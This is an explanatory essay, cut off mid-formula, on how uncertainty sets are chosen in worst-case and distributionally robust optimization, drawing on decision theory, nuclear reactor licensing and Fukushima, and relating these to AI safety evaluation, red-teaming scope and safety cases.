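# Who chooses the uncertainty set when alignment is optimized for the worst case

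## What worst-case optimization is, and what the uncertainty set does

Worst-case optimization is a way to choose between designs, policies or trained models without knowing what conditions they will face. The chooser specifies a set of possible conditions, finds the condition in which each candidate does worst, and picks the candidate whose worst result is least bad. The method comes from statistics, operations research and control engineering. Machine-learning researchers use it to train models that hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. People who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as humans intend) reason similarly when they ask whether a model is safe to release.

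The set of possible conditions is usually called the *uncertainty set*. The method's guarantees apply only to conditions in that set, which someone has to specify before the method can be used.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard form of the problem, which in slightly lighter notation is

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;\xi)\right]$$

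In the formula, θ is the system, for instance all the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and Θ is the set of systems to choose from. ξ is one situation the system might meet, and the loss ℓ(θ; ξ) is a number for how badly the system does there. Q is a probability distribution that gives how often each situation comes up, and the 𝔼 term is the average loss under Q. The maximum is the worst of these averages over every Q in the uncertainty set 𝒰, and the minimum selects the system whose worst average is lowest. This rule is called *minimax*, or maximin when outcomes are measured as gains instead of losses. 𝒰 can also include a single scenario, as a distribution with all its weight on one situation.

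If the chosen system has a worst average loss of 0.2 over the distributions in 𝒰, its average loss is at most 0.2 under every one of them, and nobody needs to know which is the real one. The calculation gives no bound for a distribution outside 𝒰. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) makes this limit explicit. It lists as a basic assumption that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the actual data fall within the set, which the user has specified beforehand.

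### How the list decides the answer

Take two options and their losses in three scenarios.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst of 1 and 2 | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 12 | 90 | 12 | 90 |
| Option B | 20 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 25 |

If the chooser lists only scenarios 1 and 2, minimax picks A, because its worst loss is 12 and B's is 22. Adding scenario 3 raises A's worst loss to 90 and B's to 25, so minimax picks B. Minimax doesn't use probabilities, so adding scenario 3 changes the choice no matter how rarely that scenario occurs.

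A longer list of scenarios does not always lead to a safer choice. If we add a fourth scenario in which both options lose 100, the worst case for each becomes 100. Minimax then ranks the options equally, and their losses in the first three scenarios no longer affect the decision.

In *Minimizing worst case error*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2020) imagines a customer who wants a program that computes the sine of a number. Cook's first program uses a polynomial that is accurate to within 10⁻⁸ for any number between 0 and 2π. The customer asks about larger numbers, for which the worst-case error is unlimited because the polynomial grows without limit while the sine stays between −1 and 1. Cook's second program is accurate for every valid 64-bit number. The customer then asks what happens if he types the wrong number. Cook objects that this is unfair, but the customer insists, so the third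 program returns 0 whatever anyone types, which keeps the error from ever exceeding 1.

The third program is optimal on the enlarged set. If the customer could have meant any number, the right answer could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever he typed. A program that returns *c* can therefore be off by as much as 1 + |*c*|, which is smallest when *c* is 0. The accurate program sometimes returns a value close to 1 when the customer wanted −1, so its worst error is about 2, and minimax ranks it below the third program, which always returns 0.

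Cook concludes that a worst case is always relative to some set of scenarios, and that a person with more imagination can always come up with a bigger set. Leaving out the far-fetched scenarios may be quite reasonable. But far-fetched means improbable, so whoever leaves them out is relying on probability. This is awkward because part of the appeal of worst-case optimization is that it seems not to need probability.

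The solution with the best worst case can still be a bad one. In the comments on *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, a post on a discussion site for alignment researchers called the Alignment Forum, one commenter observes that people care about finding an acceptable solution, and that the minimax solution will mostly be unacceptably bad. Some program always has the lowest worst-case error, but that error can be too large to accept, as it is for the program that returns 0.

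### Average-case training and distribution shift

Most machine learning uses no uncertainty set. In *average-case training*, also known as empirical risk minimization, the developer looks for the model with the lowest mean loss on the training data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents this objective alongside the worst-case one. The formulas differ only slightly, in that the average-case objective has no maximum and uses the single distribution formed by the training examples instead of a set of distributions.

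Average-case reasoning instead requires a probability for every scenario. If scenario 3 in the table above has probability *p* and scenarios 1 and 2 split the rest evenly, option A loses 11 + 79*p* on average and option B loses 21 + 4*p*. A is the better choice when *p* is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If scenario 3 has a probability of one in a thousand, the average losses are roughly 11 and 21, so A is clearly better on average, but a minimax chooser with all three scenarios on the list would still take B.

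Neither attitude looks right in general. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out that people rarely know the true distribution precisely, and that decisions tuned to one distribution can be sensitive to mistakes in it. Pure worst-case reasoning treats every possibility in the set alike and can be too conservative to use. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) is a compromise between the two. Its uncertainty set, called the *ambiguity set*, consists of probability distributions. Part of DRO's theoretical support comes from economics, where Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a decision rule of this form in 1989.

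To see how the compromise works in the table, suppose the chooser will not commit to a value of *p* but will cap it. Both averages rise with *p*, so the worst distribution is the one at the cap. With a cap of 5 per cent, the worst averages are about 15 for A and 21 for B, and the choice is A. With a cap of 20 per cent, they are about 27 and 22, and the choice is B. The cap acts as a *radius*, which limits how far distributions in the set may lie from a central one, here the distribution with *p* equal to 0. If the radius is zero, the set contains only that central distribution. According to an earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019), an ambiguity set that contains only the true distribution gives ordinary average-case optimization, and one that contains every distribution over the possible outcomes gives the pure worst case.

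The practical reason for wanting a set at all is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the two come from the same distribution, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that deployment often breaks this assumption. Write *P* for the training distribution and *Q* for the one in deployment. The gap between the loss a developer measures in training and the average loss users will see splits into two parts:

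$$R_Q(\theta) - \hat{R}_P(\theta) = \left[R_P(\theta) - \hat{R}_P(\theta)\right] + \left[R_Q(\theta) - R_P(\theta)\right]$$

Here R̂ is the measured training loss and R is the true average loss under the distribution named. The first bracket comes from the finite sample, and classical theory bounds it. The second comes from the shift, and a larger sample from *P* does not guarantee that it is small. A worst-case method bounds the deployment loss R_Q directly if *Q* is in 𝒰.

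*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shift, all of which could affect a filter for abusive messages. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the standard for abuse does not, as when users write in an unfamiliar dialect. In label shift, abuse becomes more or less common but reads the same, as when it is twice as common one week. In concept shift, the correct label for a familiar message changes, as when a harmless word becomes a slur.

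That last case shows that familiar-looking inputs don't prove that conditions are familiar, a point *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes about prediction in general. Systems that act face a further difficulty because they may get new tools, permissions and users after testing, and their own behaviour can change which situations they encounter next. The same paper, without specifying a kind of distance, rejects any general rule that a larger distance between distributions means a larger risk of catastrophe. A small shift in a rare but consequential case can matter more than a large one elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a system safer by increasing the radius, because the radius measures only how far the set extends, and the harm may depend on the direction of the shift.

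### Four kinds of uncertainty set

In DRO, the uncertainty set contains distributions. It is often a ball, meaning every distribution within some radius of the training data. The designer must also choose how to measure distance, and Dong notes that this choice decides which shifts the set covers. A divergence measures how much the probabilities themselves differ, so the worst distribution reweights the training examples, whereas a Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so the worst distribution can put weight on nearby examples that the data never contained.

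Designers can also build the set from named groups. One dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used contains pairs of sentences, which a model must sort by whether they contradict each other. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can learn to look for those words and ignore the meaning. This shortcut fails on contradictory pairs without such words, so they put those pairs in a separate group. Their uncertainty set contains every possible mixture of the groups. A mixture's average loss can't exceed the loss in its worst group, so finding the maximum over infinitely many mixtures only requires comparing the average losses of a few groups.

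*Adversarial training* takes the worst case over altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set 𝒮 of allowed perturbations, for example all changes to an image that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount, and solve

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{a \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell(\theta;\, x+a,\, y)\right]$$

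where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *P* the distribution they come from, ℓ the loss as before and *a* the alteration. The maximum now sits inside the average, because the attacker may choose a different alteration for each image. If the resulting loss is small enough, no allowed attack will fool the network. An attacker with other means at hand is free to try.

In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail before others do. The uncertainty set consists of harms and attackers, described in a *threat model* that states who might cause harm and with what aims, access and resources. The *scope* of a test says which of these it covers, on which version of the model and under what conditions. The red team searches for the worst case rather than computing it. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a team with a predefined list of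 harms will miss any harm that the list omits, however efficiently it searches. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harmful answers depends not only on the model but also on the threat model, the way of eliciting answers, the scoring rule and the sampling, much as the choice between A and B depended on the set.

The last kind of set contains hazards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), this kind of safety work always begins by scoping the system and identifying its hazards, so any hazard missing from the list is also missing from the argument. The minimax formula is only an analogy here, because a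 developer who writes a safety case is not usually comparing all possible systems and rarely has a loss figure for each hazard. The developer argues that one system is good enough across the whole list, which is the same demand for an acceptable worst case that the sine program failed to meet.

### What to ask of a set

Robust optimization textbooks leave the choice of uncertainty set to the user, but the people who choose the set may not be the ones who bear the losses. Gaikwad finds that the standard safety benchmarks reflect the teams behind them, with English prompts and the legal and institutional assumptions of a few countries. The set can also be chosen informally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looked at how leading AI developers identify hazards and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no description of a systematic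 method.

The next question is whether a system's failure lay inside the uncertainty set. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. A longer or cleverer search might have caught a harm that was in the set, but repeating the same search ten times could still have missed one that was not. The two kinds of failure can look identical in a news report, but they call for different repairs. Some failures outside the set are probably unavoidable. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

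Widening the set has drawbacks. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general set can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for distributions that will never occur, and Dong lists lower average usefulness among the limitations of robust training for language models. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) says that an ambiguity set should extend beyond the observed data, stay realistic, and still leave a problem that a computer can solve. Meeting the first requirement makes the other two harder to meet. In the two-option example, protecting against scenario 3 made the outcome worse by 10 in each of the other scenarios. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how often scenario 3 occurs, which the minimax chooser declined to estimate.

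## Scenario lists in decision theory and reactor licensing, 1939 to 2011

The statistician Abraham Wald, who invented the minimax rule, had a principled reason for not estimating how often a scenario occurs. He brought minimax procedures into statistics in a 1939 paper that, according to the encyclopedia article *Decision theory*, also treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem. Wald belonged to a school that took probability to mean long-run frequency. On that view, a coin has a probability of landing heads, but one cannot give a probability that the speed of light lies between two figures, because it has a single value and there is no run of cases to count. A decision may still depend on that value. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, explains that Wald therefore looked for a rule that did not use such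 probabilities, and comparing worst cases meets that requirement.

### Minimax and minimax regret

Savage recalls that Wald frankly proposed the rule "without any motivation", saying only that it might appeal to some people. Wald's form of the rule did not appeal to Savage, who explained why using the example of a person whose ladder may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old one costs 10 if it is defective, because of the injury, and gains 1 if it is sound. The worst loss is 1 for replacing the ladder and 10 for using it, so Wald's rule favours replacement.

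Now suppose the person can first test the ladder for free, with a test that is wrong one time in twenty. Someone who trusts the test and has a defective ladder will lose 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 on average, which is still more than the 1 lost by throwing the ladder away. A person who follows Wald's rule therefore throws it away whatever the test shows, which Savage thought absurd. A better test doesn't help unless it never passes a defective ladder.

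His remedy was to count only the part of a loss that a better choice would have avoided. Statisticians now call this quantity *regret*, a word Savage himself avoided because he found it charged with emotion. If ℓ(a, s) is the loss from option *a* in state *s*, the regret is

$$r(a,s) = \ell(a,s) - \min_{a'} \ell(a',s)$$

and the minimax-regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Replacing a sound ladder carries a regret of 2, and using a defective one a regret of 9. Always replacing therefore has a worst regret of 2, while trusting the test has a worst expected regret of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the person now has a reason to use the test.

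The two rules can lead to different choices even without a test. Say a householder can pay 10 for a flood barrier that works perfectly, or pay nothing and lose 12 if the river floods.

| | Loss, no flood | Loss, flood | Worst loss | Regret, no flood | Regret, flood | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No barrier | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Minimax favours the barrier, whereas minimax regret favours having none. The two rules coincide when the best available result is zero in every state, which, according to Savage, Wald regarded as the typical case.

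Regret depends on the list of options as well as the list of states, so whoever sets up the problem has to get both right. Suppose the householder can also buy an insurance policy that costs 25 and pays 37 after a flood. The loss with the policy is 25 in a dry year and 0 in a flood. The worst regret is now 12 for going without a barrier, still 10 for the barrier, and 25 for the policy. Adding the policy therefore makes the rule recommend the barrier, even though the rule rejects the policy itself.

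Savage gave an example of the regret rule going wrong. Someone in the early 1950s is offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, one would flip a coin to decide whether to accept. Savage expected any reader to see that betting against obsolescence was a sound investment. He thought the rule tolerable when its worst regret was small compared with what other serious options risked in states that common sense did not find nearly incredible, a condition that requires a judgement of probability. In his preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

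Savage also interpreted the minimax rule as a rule for committees. The members' opinions take the place of the states, and the committee chooses the option that minimizes the largest loss any member expects. Savage called this "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty. In practice, he supposed, a single investigator would apply the rule on behalf of a whole field. That investigator would choose the uncertainty set by including every opinion the field considers reasonable and leaving out those that colleagues would find utterly absurd.

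### A set of probabilities derived from choices

Savage's own theory gives each rational person a single probability distribution, which an observer can work out from the person's choices. Daniel Ellsberg challenged it in 1961 with a thought experiment about two urns, each holding 100 black and red balls. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A bet on the right colour pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between black and red within each urn, yet prefer to bet on urn A. No single distribution fits these choices, because preferring urn A for either colour implies that black and red each have a probability below one half in urn B, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

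In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that such a person holds a set of probability distributions, or priors, and values each bet at its lowest average under any of them. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, a bet on either colour is worth $40, compared with $50 for urn A (counting each dollar as equally valuable).

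They derived this rule from six conditions on a person's preferences between *acts*. An act specifies an outcome for every state of the world. Mixing two acts means using a random draw with fixed odds to decide which act's outcome the person receives.

1. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are consistent: whoever prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* also prefers *f* to *h*.
2. Mixing two acts in the same proportion with a sure thing never reverses the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this certainty-independence. The classical version allows mixing with any act.
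3. If *f* is better than *g* and *g* is better than *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and some other mixture is worse.
4. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. This is uncertainty aversion.
6. The person is not indifferent between everything.

The second and fifth conditions are new. In urn B, a bet on black and a bet on red are equally good. A half-and-half mixture of the two gives an even chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn, so the mixture is a hedge. The fifth condition allows the person to prefer the mixture to either bet, which the classical independence condition forbids.

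By their theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the first five conditions exactly when there are a utility function *u* and a closed, convex set *C* of probability distributions such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

where the curved sign on the left means "is at least as good as". In distributionally robust optimization, *C* is the ambiguity set. With the sixth condition added, *C* is unique.

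Gilboa and Schmeidler construct *C* from a person's preferences, so it is unique only in the sense that one person's choices fit one set. Someone who would pay at most $40 for a bet on either colour in urn B has a set running from 40 to 60 per cent. Someone who would pay at most $10 has a set from 10 to 90 per cent. A person who would pay $50 has a single distribution and is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. One who would pay nothing has a set that excludes no mix at all, which some alignment theorists regard as no guidance. All four can satisfy every condition of the theorem. It gives no reason to prefer one of them over another, and it does not require the set to match the evidence about the urn.

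Gilboa and Schmeidler mention that *C* can also be read as the set of distributions possible in a given statistical problem. Their conditions then support Wald's criterion, but the set comes from whoever stated the problem.

### Maximin for regulators

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this distinction to government agencies in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He uses the term *Knightian uncertainty* for situations in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He sets aside what he calls ignorance, where people don't know even what kinds of harm they face. This makes the question tractable, but a list of outcomes is most likely to be incomplete when people are ignorant in this sense.

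The case for maximin in these situations goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what maximin secures, and would find the worst results of the alternatives unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, it seems foolhardy to choose the first for an extra $50.

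Gardiner adds that only "credible threats" should count. Without such a limit, anyone could block any action by inventing a catastrophe. But Sunstein points out in a footnote that people who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must be able to say something about its probability after all. The sine program raised the same difficulty.

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. One is that the argument for it is trivial, because anybody would pay a dollar to remove an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, but real precautions cost a great deal and Rawls's condition that people care little about gains rarely holds. Another, raised by economists, is that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, so people would reject a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. Sunstein answers that this example assumes known probabilities, which Knightian uncertainty rules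 out. He accepts that the objection has force when the probability is unknown but lies within a narrow range of small values.

Others, including Milton Friedman, deny that such uncertainty exists, arguing that an observer can always infer probabilities from people's choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strange noises, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. He largely accepts the remaining objection, that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

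He advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what following maximin would give up. If allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, a regulator following maximin would ban it, but a sensible regulator might well refuse to. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of less severe but still serious hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that are nearly certain.

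This is good advice about when to use the rule, but it takes the outcomes as given, and Sunstein concedes that in the hardest cases "nothing in decision theory can specify that judgment". He cites older applications, including nuclear power, for which the philosopher Jon Elster recommended maximin in 1983. By then reactor regulators had been arguing for decades about which accidents to count.

### Design-basis accidents

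A *design-basis accident* is one that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand. The operator and the regulator settle on a list of such accidents, such as a sudden loss of the water that cools the reactor core. The operator then shows by deliberately pessimistic calculation that the plant would contain its radioactive material in each. Wellock (2021), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes this in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* as one part of an early safety philosophy that relied on engineering judgement. Another part was *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection, with the containment building around the reactor as the last.

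Regulators used the word "credible" to limit which accidents belonged on the list. A proposed US siting rule in the NRC's archive starts from the premise that designers should plan for the most hazardous release of radioactive material from any accident with a credible likelihood of occurring during the reactor's lifetime. In effect, this is minimax over a set of accidents limited by an informal judgement of probability.

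Accidents beyond that edge could be very bad. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that if a reactor lost its coolant and its emergency cooling and containment also failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both regulated and promoted nuclear power, called the probability "exceedingly low" and admitted that nobody would ever know exactly how low.

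In 1966 reviewers realized that the molten core of a large new reactor might burn through both its vessel and the containment building. The physicist Alvin Weinberg later wrote that his colleagues had until then counted on the containment to hold in every case. The AEC responded mainly by demanding more reliable emergency cooling, so that it could treat a meltdown as not credible. An industry body went further, asserting that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". Meanwhile, the reactor maker General Electric complained that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

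### Farmer's curve and the turn to probabilities

In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected to the line between credible and incredible accidents and, according to Wellock, found regulation by design-basis accidents arbitrary. Two accidents with almost the same probability can fall on opposite sides of the line, and the plant then has to withstand only one of them. Farmer wanted to examine a spectrum of events, each with a probability and a consequence. He drew a curve that limited the permitted frequency of an accident according to how much radioactive iodine it would release. If the limit were inversely proportional to the release, an accident ten times as large would have to be ten times as rare. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so his curve required large accidents to be rarer than that.

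A curve of this kind is only as useful as the probability estimates that people check against it. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. Such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant. Epler put the chance of a failed shutdown at one in a thousand, which would mean about one such accident a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, an estimate that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called "nonsense". The estimates differed partly because Epler allowed for a single cause, such as a fire or a shared manufacturing defect, that disables several backups at once. A defect of that sort had already disabled shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

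The AEC commissioned a full study in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of valves, pumps and power supplies combine to make a system fail. Given a failure rate for each component, analysts can compute the probability that the whole system fails. The method became known as *probabilistic risk assessment*. The commission also had political motives, and several of its leaders hoped the result would reassure the public. One commissioner, James Ramey, said he was against the study if it showed even one life lost.

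The 1974 draft put the probability of a meltdown at one in 17,000, roughly sixty times the expected one in a million. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, and little came from the dramatic accidents the design basis focused on. General Electric had been right about the list but not about the odds. Critics found serious flaws in the calculations, and the NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. Its reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident later that year, because the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident.

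Analysts still had to make a list of accidents after the line between credible and incredible ones was given up. The National Academies describe probabilistic risk assessment as an attempt to identify all the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, and a sequence that nobody thinks of gets no probability. Before the study began, Hanauer had doubted that analysts could be sure they had considered every way a plant might fail. The NRC's summary of the finished study includes the question of how anybody knows that the study covered all accidents. Writers of AI safety cases now face the same question about hazards.

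### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, sent a team of experts that May. The team reported in *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) that the plant's defences could withstand waves of at most 5.7 metres. The larger waves that hit the plant were over 14 metres high.

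The original figure was lower still, at 3.122 metres above the local reference level. According to the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), no guideline for choosing a tsunami height existed when the plant was designed. Engineers used the highest level on record, which instruments had measured after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for assessing tsunamis, and the expected height rose to 5.7 metres, about two-fifths of the height of the tsunami that struck in 2011.

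Tsunamis had been on the list all along, but the designers had set the radius too small. Their method also tended to make the radius too small, because a historical maximum covers only the recorded years, and further measurement can raise it but never lower it.

Some of those concerned doubted the figure before the flood. A later IAEA report, quoted by International Business Times, found that TEPCO took no interim measures when new analysis produced higher estimates, and that the Japanese regulator did not require the company to act promptly. The report attributed this partly to a belief, "reinforced over many decades", in the robustness of the plants' technical design. Better information about the uncertainty set existed, but TEPCO, which would have had to pay for a larger set, was slow to use it.

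### Beyond the design basis

When an accident falls outside the scenario list, reactor regulators can lengthen the list, replace it with probabilities, or add protection that does not depend on it. Since Fukushima, they have combined all three.

The IAEA's design standard requires designers to consider *design extension conditions*, which are accidents that are more severe than the design basis or involve additional failures. Designers must derive these conditions from engineering judgement, pessimistic calculation and probabilistic assessment, then plan "practicable provisions" to prevent them or limit their consequences (requirement reproduced in lecture slides from Tokai University, 2025). This lengthens the list of accidents designers must consider, but the obligation to guard against the added ones is softer. The longer list would have helped at Fukushima only if the people drawing it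 up had been willing to include a 14-metre tsunami.

Regulators can avoid depending on a scenario list by specifying what a plant must keep doing, whatever goes wrong. The IAEA mission concluded that Fukushima had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American operators to be able to keep their reactors cool after an external event beyond the design basis, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators, and finally with help from off site. This approach does not require operators to predict whether a flood, an earthquake or something else will cut the power. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, had defended the same idea in the 1960s, when he resisted relaxing the containment rules and argued for independent lines of defence that differed in nature and objective.

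Such protection also depends on assumptions. Containment buildings seemed to work against any accident until reactors grew large enough that a molten core could melt through them. The 2012 order also requires operators to protect the portable equipment from external events, so someone still has to decide how high above the water to store the pumps.

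## Setting the size of the set from data

The engineers who planned for tsunamis at Fukushima had a record of past waves but no rule for how far beyond it to plan. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has such a rule, and it is the most developed proposal for choosing an uncertainty set in a principled way. The designer treats the ambiguity set as a *confidence region*, a region that very probably contains the distribution that produced the data. The designer picks a level of confidence, say 95 per cent, and a formula converts it into the set's radius.

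The uncertainty sets in early DRO had no radius. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how many papers a newsvendor should stock if he knows only the mean and variance of demand, and took the worst case over every distribution with those two values. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set of this kind always includes some that ample data would rule out. From about 2013, researchers instead centred the set on the observed distribution and included every distribution within a certain distance of it, called the radius.

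### Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls

Suppose every case falls into one of *k* categories, and a share p̂ᵢ of the data falls into category *i*. A *divergence ball* of radius *r* contains the distributions *Q* for which

$$D(Q,\hat P) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat p_i \,\varphi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}\right) \le r$$

The weight qᵢ/p̂ᵢ is 3 when category i is three times as common under *Q* as in the data. The convex function φ equals zero when the weight is 1. Choosing φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and φ(t) = t − 1 − log t gives a form of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The usual definition also requires *Q* to give no probability to anything absent from the data, so a hospital whose records contain only adults can use such a ball to prepare a model for older patients but not for children.

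A *Wasserstein ball* has no such restriction. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability around:

$$W(\hat P, Q) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\pi}\left[\lVert \xi-\xi' \rVert\right]$$

where π is a plan that says how much probability to move from each observed case ξ to each new case ξ′. Moving 10 per cent of the probability a distance of 2 costs 0.2. The hospital's ball can now include a patient of 17 at little cost and a child of 5 at a higher one. In exchange, the designer has to decide how far apart two cases are, for instance how many points of blood pressure equal one year of age, and the data do not settle that.

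An older model from robust statistics allows a small fraction of cases to be anything. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) note in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* that this can make the worst-case loss infinite unless the designer assumes limits on the losses or the possible cases. If the worst case is infinite for every candidate, minimax can't rank them, just as it couldn't rank two options that both lost 100 in an added scenario.

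### The radius as a margin of error

A worst-case bound holds whenever the true distribution lies in the set, so a set that contains it with 95 per cent probability gives a bound that holds with at least that probability. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, sets out this argument along with a standard radius for divergence balls, which he takes from Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013):

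$$r = \frac{\varphi''(1)}{2n}\;\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95}$$

Here *n* is the number of samples, and φ″(1) is the curvature of φ at 1, which is 1 for the KL divergence and 2 for chi-squared. The last factor is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula follows from a large-sample theorem about how much the observed shares tend to differ from the true ones. It is still used, for example in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025).

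A training set might have 1,000 cases, 100 of them from a minority group. There are two categories, so the chi-squared factor is 3.84 and the KL radius is 3.84/2,000, or about 0.0019. The ball contains minority shares from about 8.2 to 12.0 per cent. With 100,000 cases and the same 10 per cent share, the radius is a hundred times smaller and the range narrows to between 9.8 and 10.2 per cent.

Suppose a customer uses the system where the group makes up 30 per cent of cases. The divergence between that distribution and the data is about 0.116, which is 60 times the radius for the smaller sample and 6,000 times the radius for the larger one. By the same formula, the ball would include the customer's distribution only if the sample contained no more than about 16 cases.

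If the model gets 40 per cent of minority cases wrong and 5 per cent of the others, its error rate is 8.5 per cent in the data and at most 9.2 per cent within the smaller sample's ball. In the new place, its error rate is 15.5 per cent. Collecting more data lowers the bound to 8.6 per cent, which is even further from the error rate in the new place.

The formula is correct for *sampling error*, which depends on which cases happened to end up in the sample. That error shrinks as the sample grows, and in the limit, as Kuhn and colleagues note, DRO becomes ordinary optimization under the distribution that produced the data. The gap between training loss and deployment loss has two parts, and a confidence radius covers only the part due to the finite sample.

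Shifts often have causes that no sample could reveal. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would stop buying. Its model was trained on customers who first bought something between January and September 2012. That October the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, though it had never before offered more than 20 per cent off.

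The retailer later applied both types of model to customers who had joined after the promotion began. For the neural network, the chance of ranking a departing customer above a loyal one, a standard measure of such models, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The other model's score fell by about as much. The new customers differed from the earlier ones, and large emailed discounts, which used to predict that a customer would leave, now predicted that they would stay. More data on customers from before October would have made the retailer more confident in a pattern that no longer held.

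For Wasserstein balls the confidence radius has the opposite defect of being too large. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) derives it from a theorem on how quickly a sample comes to resemble its source. In the form given by *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), for a large enough sample it is

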